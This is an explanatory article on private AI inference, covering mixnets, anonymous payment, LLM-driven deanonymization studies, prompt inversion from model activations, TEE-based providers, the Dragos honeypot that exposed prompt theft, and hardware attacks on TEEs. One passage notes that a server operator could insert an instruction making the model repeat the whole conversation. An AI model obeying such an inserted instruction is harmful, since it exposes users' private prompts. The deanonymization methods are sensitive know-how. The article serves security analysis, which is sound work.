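The participant with the $5 budget replied that privacy would also need at least a mixnet and a small local model that cleans up prompts. A mixnet is a network of relays that collects messages from many users, delays and shuffles them, and passes them on, so the provider cannot use internet addresses to tell who sent what. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin recommends combining mixnets with anonymous payment for search engines and other online services as well.

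IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, estimates that mixnets add a delay of seconds to minutes and considers them unsuitable for anything in real time. A person can wait ten seconds for one answer, but an agent that calls a model fifty times for one task would spend more than eight minutes waiting for the relays. Mixnets also provide little privacy when few people use them, which discourages the first users from joining.

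The local model would remove names, addresses and other private details before a prompt leaves the laptop. Buterin would eventually like it to do most of the work itself, determine when to call a stronger model, and word those queries to reveal as little as possible. Withholding private details is harder for a legal or medical question than for his elliptic-curve function, because the details that identify the person often determine the answer.

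### Recognising people by what they write

The hardest problem for anonymous payment is that prompts without names still contain their author's vocabulary, habits and interests. Language models have made these clues much easier to use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes agents that search the web and identify the real people behind pseudonymous profiles, taking minutes per target instead of hours. In a 2026 challenge, AI-assisted analysis identified Buterin as the author of an anonymous contribution to an Ethereum proposal, though he is an easier target than most people because he has published a great deal under his own name.

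Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested texts by less famous authors. Their method starts with one anonymous text and looks for others by the same person. A quick comparison cuts tens of thousands of candidate texts to 2,000. A language model then reads these in random groups of ten and picks the two in each group that most resemble the anonymous text. The chosen texts go into new groups, and the process repeats until no more than 20 are left. The researchers run the tournament five times, at about a dollar per run, and rank the candidates by their combined scores.

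The researchers used their method to look for reviews by the same person among 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from a large AI conference. Nine reviewers supplied 25 test cases and checked the results. In 44 percent of the cases, the final shortlist of 20 included another review by the same person, compared with 0.13 percent for random guessing. The success rate was 94 percent for blog posts and 88 percent for emails. The peer-review figure is based on only 11 successes. An attacker would also still have to narrow down the shortlist and connect it to a name.

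Prompts are usually much shorter than reviews or blog posts, so it was unclear how far these results applied to them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested real prompts in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* In their scenario, customers use a provider under their own names for a while, then switch to an anonymous service. The provider compares the new conversations with the old ones using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style.

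| Data | Known users with a conversation correctly identified | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Chat (programmers using coding agents) | about 50–75% | at most 5% |
| WildChat (general chatbot use) | up to about 10% | at most 1% |

The attack identified programmers most often, perhaps because they keep returning to the same project. The test included only about 30 programmers, and a person counted as identified if the attack matched any one of their conversations. The attack also wrongly matched up to 10 percent of the people who had no earlier account. If half of an anonymous service's users had earlier accounts with a provider and half did not, a provider using the attack on ordinary chats would wrongly match about as many people as it correctly identified. Such matches would be poor evidence in court but may still be useful to an advertiser.

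Pham and colleagues then tried to disguise who wrote the prompts. One tool rewrote every prompt in the same formal style. Another, from an anonymous-inference project called Open Anonymity, replaced names with placeholders and removed unusual capitals, emoji and catchphrases. Neither made people much harder to identify. The researchers also added text meant to mislead the provider's software about the topic, which made it harder to group conversations by author but barely reduced the share of people identified. These results weaken the case for Buterin's cleaning step, at least for people whose provider already has their old chats. People who never had an account are harder to identify, but the provider can still group many of their conversations, and a single careless detail may then reveal who wrote the whole group.

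Defenders of the protocol reply that payment and content are separate problems, and that people still encrypt web traffic even though websites can recognise a browser in other ways. The participant who proposed mixnets argued that even if content and timing identify someone in 80 percent of their requests, the other 20 percent stay anonymous and may concern a completely different subject. With an ordinary account, all of the requests are linked to the person's name. Anonymous payment improves on that, but nobody can know beforehand which requests will stay anonymous.

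### Misuse, and a deposit that nobody keeps

Anonymity also protects abusers, because AI companies use accounts and logs to find them. Anthropic's millions of bans and OpenAI's reports of child sexual exploitation show how much enforcement relies on accounts, although the totals do not measure how much harm it prevents.

With unlinkable requests, a provider can still refuse an obviously dangerous prompt, but it can no longer ban the sender or notice that twenty harmless-looking questions from one person add up to a plan for an attack.

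Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit, S, on top of D. If a prompt breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon, the provider can have the contract destroy S. The provider cannot keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The blockchain records each destroyed deposit, so outsiders can see how often a provider does this. Buterin has since suggested that an AI model agreed on in advance could judge whether a prompt broke the rules.

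Their description leaves out an important step, which is how the contract finds the offending user's stake in order to burn it. The provider gives the contract the nullifier of the offending request, but the nullifier is supposed to reveal nothing about which deposit it belongs to. A workable version might make users prove, before they spend or withdraw anything, that none of their tickets is on a public list of violations.

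The provider must also read prompts to enforce its rules. If sealed hardware hid the prompts, the check for rule violations would have to run inside that hardware, where the provider couldn't see it.

The threat of losing S won't deter a determined abuser. Someone who expects to steal $10,000 with the model's help will gladly lose $50, and burning the stake comes too late if the model has already answered. Bans won't stop such a person either, because a banned user can open another account. A larger stake would deter more people, but it would also exclude those who cannot afford it and make every mistake more expensive.

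Wrongful burns are hard to correct because a user who appeals has to show somebody the prompt, which may be exactly what they wanted to keep private. This also makes providers hard to audit. Evidence is optional and may be only a hash, and outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the prompt broke a rule, but publishing the prompt would expose the user. A provider earns nothing from a false accusation but loses only some reputation, so I expect cautious companies to burn too often.

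### From proposal to product

The Ethereum Foundation launched a working version, zkAPI, at the start of October 2026 (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models*). It built the system with the Open Anonymity Project. Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)* describes the project as the work of two doctoral students, Ken Liu at Stanford and Erik Chi at the University of Michigan. A month after the launch, *zkAPI Turns Private API Billing Into a Proof and Settlement Test* (Smith, 2026) still called zkAPI experimental and noted that some metadata remains visible.

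The launch does not mean that any AI company has agreed to take such payments. One participant in the February discussion expected small, privacy-minded resellers such as PPQ.ai and Venice to adopt the protocol first, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to adopt it only if they were losing customers. Another participant thought OpenAI could not adopt it because of rules requiring businesses to identify their customers.

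A reseller can let people use a company's AI without identifying themselves by accepting anonymous payments and forwarding their prompts through its own account. The AI company then sees a single customer, and if one of the reseller's users breaks the rules, the company may ban the account they all depend on. The reseller would therefore have a strong reason to read and police the prompts itself.

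## Decentralized networks that sell inference in sealed hardware

Even when a user pays anonymously, whoever runs the model can read the prompt. A decentralized compute network is a market, usually with its own digital coin, in which many independent owners rent out computers. Without further protection, these owners can read the prompts their computers process. A prompt that would have gone to OpenAI goes instead to a stranger, who has less reputation to lose and may have joined the network in order to read prompts.

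Hiding the prompt from the computer's owner requires a separate technology, the trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that the owner cannot read its contents. A network can be decentralized or private without being both, though marketers often treat the two as the same thing.

### Why splitting a model does not hide the prompt

Some networks divide a large model among several computers, since few people own one large enough to hold it all. A model consists of layers that process the text in turn, so one computer can run the first twenty layers and send the results to the next computer. The second computer's owner receives only long lists of numbers, one for each token, but may still be able to work out the text from them.

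When a model's layers are split between two owners' machines, the second owner can recover the prompt from the numbers the first machine sends, provided they have a copy of the same open-weight model. In an ordinary chatbot model, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The second owner can therefore run every possible first token through the first twenty layers, keep the one that produces the numbers that arrived, and repeat this for each later token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 500-token prompt takes at most 75 million trials, which is feasible. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always produce different numbers, and they recovered exact prompts from those numbers.

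*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, says that privacy techniques that don't rely on special hardware, such as disguising the numbers, either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

### A prompt's path through a TEE

In 2025, Biderman and colleagues at Stanford built a prototype that shows how TEE-based inference works. It uses Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor with a confidential mode, together with an AMD processor that protects the rest of the program.

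Before sending anything, the user's app requests an attestation, a certificate that identifies the code running in the TEE and is signed with keys the manufacturer built into the chip. The app checks the signature and compares the code's fingerprint with the one the developers published. The user still has to trust the chip maker and whoever makes the comparison. If the seller's website does the checking, the user is trusting the seller again. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin recommends TEEs only to people who verify the attestation on their own device.

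The app and the TEE then agree on a new key for the session, and the app encrypts the prompt. The certificate has to cover the TEE's side of this exchange, or an impostor could show a genuine certificate and supply its own key. A gateway, such as a company that resells the service, may pass the encrypted prompt along. It can't read the prompt, but it can see when the request came, how large it was and anything sent unencrypted.

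Inside the TEE, one program decrypts the prompt and passes it to another that runs the model. The TEE then encrypts the answer and sends it back. Because the model works on readable text, the user must trust both programs' developers not to have added a logging function or left in a serious bug. If the code is published, outsiders can look for either, but they may not take the time.

Sealed hardware slows larger models very little. Biderman and colleagues found that the protection reduced requests handled per second by 22 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.3 percent for one with 32 billion. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between the two processors, and a large model spends far more of its time calculating. Checking the attestation adds 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat. An agent waits for this check only once per session, whereas a mixnet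 delays every call.

The slowdown grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests together. The researchers consider batches that large unusual for chat, but a busy commercial provider may well use them to save money. Their prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source system software, so its users still had to trust Microsoft.

### What NEAR AI and Phala offer

NEAR AI is the trading name of Jasnah Inc., a company associated with the NEAR blockchain. It runs open models in TEEs and advertises "Private AI inference you can verify". Its customers include the browser company Brave, whose assistant Leo uses the service. For cybersecurity work, NEAR AI also sells "uncensored" models, which developers have altered to no longer refuse requests.

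Phala, another crypto project, sells only TEE-based inference. The security researcher Andrew Miller explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that Phala promises not to store prompts after answering them (zero data retention) and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps this promise. An ordinary provider can make the same promise, but its customers can't check it.

Both projects have a coin. Users pay transaction fees on the NEAR blockchain in NEAR, and PHA is the coin of Phala's network. The encryption and the chips hide the prompts, and the coins play no part in this. But the coins give their holders a reason to promote the projects, in addition to the companies' own interest in selling inference.

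The services are also less decentralized than their origins suggest. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how, after a break-in in November 2026, the company revoked every administrator's credentials, took a chat product offline and updated all of its inference servers. The response was sensible, but only a central operator could have carried it out, and a government that wanted the service closed could go to that operator.

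The same report describes data taken from systems outside the sealed hardware. The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some account balances for about 100 users. The intruder also reached 18 AI agents on an older system without a TEE and retrieved data including their chat history. Attestation does not cover such systems, so NEAR AI's customers have to rely on the company's promises about them, as they would with OpenAI.

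### Moore's planted secrets

The best evidence on how inference providers treat prompts comes from HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos and creator of Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore reports sending two million prompts that contained secrets as bait. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that between July and November, Moore's team put unique web links and login credentials into the prompts, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, and waited for somebody to use them. Because each secret appeared in only one place, any use of it showed which prompt somebody had read.

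Attackers had broken into three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the thief copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the thief was evidently copying traffic where it entered the system. Real customers' prompts passed through the same machines, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly took those too.

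Other leaks required no break-in. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices and logged the traffic they received. They appeared to be individuals with home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. This is a case of the danger of an open market without TEEs being observed in practice. Customers could not avoid it just by choosing a reputable seller, because one intermediary was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

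Requests for zero data retention made little difference. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Moore does not name, opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Software can open links automatically, so this alone doesn't prove that anybody there read the prompts. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

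OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes its customers' requests among many providers, responded to the findings by removing three providers, as it announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also stopped listing 125 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, as eligible for zero data retention. It took this step for some endpoints only as a precaution, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. OpenRouter itself had suffered no breach. It had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

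Miller says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, but has sent it none since 11 November.

Phala published a preliminary incident report and then a detailed one. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect, and the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft. That fits Moore's finding about where the largest thief was copying, since someone who intercepts traffic at the entrance to a TEE service should get only encrypted text. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic passing through software left in bypass mode.

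A strict attestation check should detect such a mode if the setting is part of what the hardware measures. However, a customer who sends an ordinary request through a gateway doesn't connect to the TEE and cannot make the check, so the gateway would have to make it for them.

One of the three removed providers sells TEE-based inference, though all such providers together handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. Three cases are too few to conclude that TEE providers are less secure than others, but they do show that customers can pay for sealed hardware and not get its protection.

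### Bugs inside the sealed machine

NEAR AI's TEE was switched on, but the attacker still got inside. NEAR AI ran models with SGLang, a popular open-source program. SGLang's administrative controls should require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach those controls. The attacker ran code on one inference server and on 8 November could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

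NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show whether that code is safe. A customer who checked NEAR AI's certificate that week would have confirmed that the server was running exactly the published software, which contained the vulnerability.

Because the software was public, an outside reviewer nearly caught the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version since July. In August it noted that the controls had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own program separated them from the internet. It missed the two flaws that turned this weakness into a break-in. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, a 2025 review of dstack, which both NEAR AI and Phala build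 on. He knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to report bugs in such software. Volunteers therefore do much of the checking.

In November, the researcher KTibow reported a flaw in Venice, a reseller that offers end-to-end encryption on top of these services. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had also missed this flaw. The TEE encrypts its answer with a key that arrives unencrypted alongside the prompt, and Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could expose the user's questions as well by inserting an instruction to repeat the whole conversation.

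These are ordinary mistakes, and better engineering can fix them. A standard audit and a check by the user's own app would probably have prevented most of the harm. For now, though, the guarantee these companies sell depends on a handful of unpaid readers.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers published three attacks in autumn 2025 that are harder to fix because they target the hardware itself. All three require physical access to the server and only cheap equipment. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to expose protected memory on Intel's older TEEs and undermine attestation on AMD's. WireTap extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations. TEE.fail extracted such keys from newer Intel and AMD processors of the kind that AI servers use, with equipment costing less than $1,000, and showed that the stolen keys could also defeat Nvidia's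 protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

A stolen signing key is worse than a single leak because its holder can produce certificates for a TEE that doesn't exist, run the model on an unprotected machine and record everything, while every customer's check still succeeds.

Decentralization makes this threat more serious. An attacker has to bribe an employee or get past security to reach a machine in a guarded data centre, but in a network that anyone can join, the machine's owner, whom the TEE is supposed to keep out, already has physical access. Such a network could admit only machines in data centres it has inspected, but somebody would then have to decide which ones qualify.

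Buterin writes that TEEs "do get broken all the time" and should not count as cryptographic security. He still recommends them because they greatly reduce how much data leaks. His recommendation is reasonable for someone who would otherwise use an ordinary provider, because reading prompts in a TEE takes deliberate tampering, but a TEE is poor protection for a dissident whose government can seize the server.

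Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would remove the need to trust hardware, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The user would encrypt the prompt before sending it, the server would produce an encrypted answer, and only the user could read either one. A stolen server, a dishonest chip maker or a bug like the one at NEAR AI would expose only encrypted text.

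In his April 2026 post, Buterin argues that FHE requires so much computation that anyone who could afford to run a model remotely this way could also afford to run it at home. FHE is therefore useless at present for the people who need it most, those who want a model too large for their own computer. He hopes this will change.

### Competition from the large laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published designs for private inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it. This threatens the crypto projects' business, because the two companies could also make customers' questions unreadable to themselves while offering better models. NEAR AI can run only models whose parameters it can obtain, and even the best of those lag behind the closed ones.

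But the user would depend heavily on one company. OpenAI would run the servers, write the code and probably supply the app that checks the attestation. Outsiders could verify the claim only if OpenAI published enough of its code and let independent apps do the checking. If a government ordered OpenAI to change the software, a careful user might notice that the fingerprint had changed, but could not use the same model elsewhere.

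Users of open-weight models can switch between operators. If one operator closes, changes its code or receives a court order, another in a different country can run the same model, so no single order stops them all. Operators can also set different rules, as NEAR AI does with its uncensored models. This helps security researchers whose legitimate work other models refuse, but it also helps criminals get answers that those models would refuse to give.

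Much of this resilience is still theoretical. Phala lost most of its traffic when one gateway dropped it, so in practice, its customers had depended on a central intermediary. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption all rely on dstack, and a serious flaw in it could expose users of all three. Having several operators to choose from protects people if one company misbehaves or a state shuts it down, but it protects them against a shared bug only if the operators run different software.
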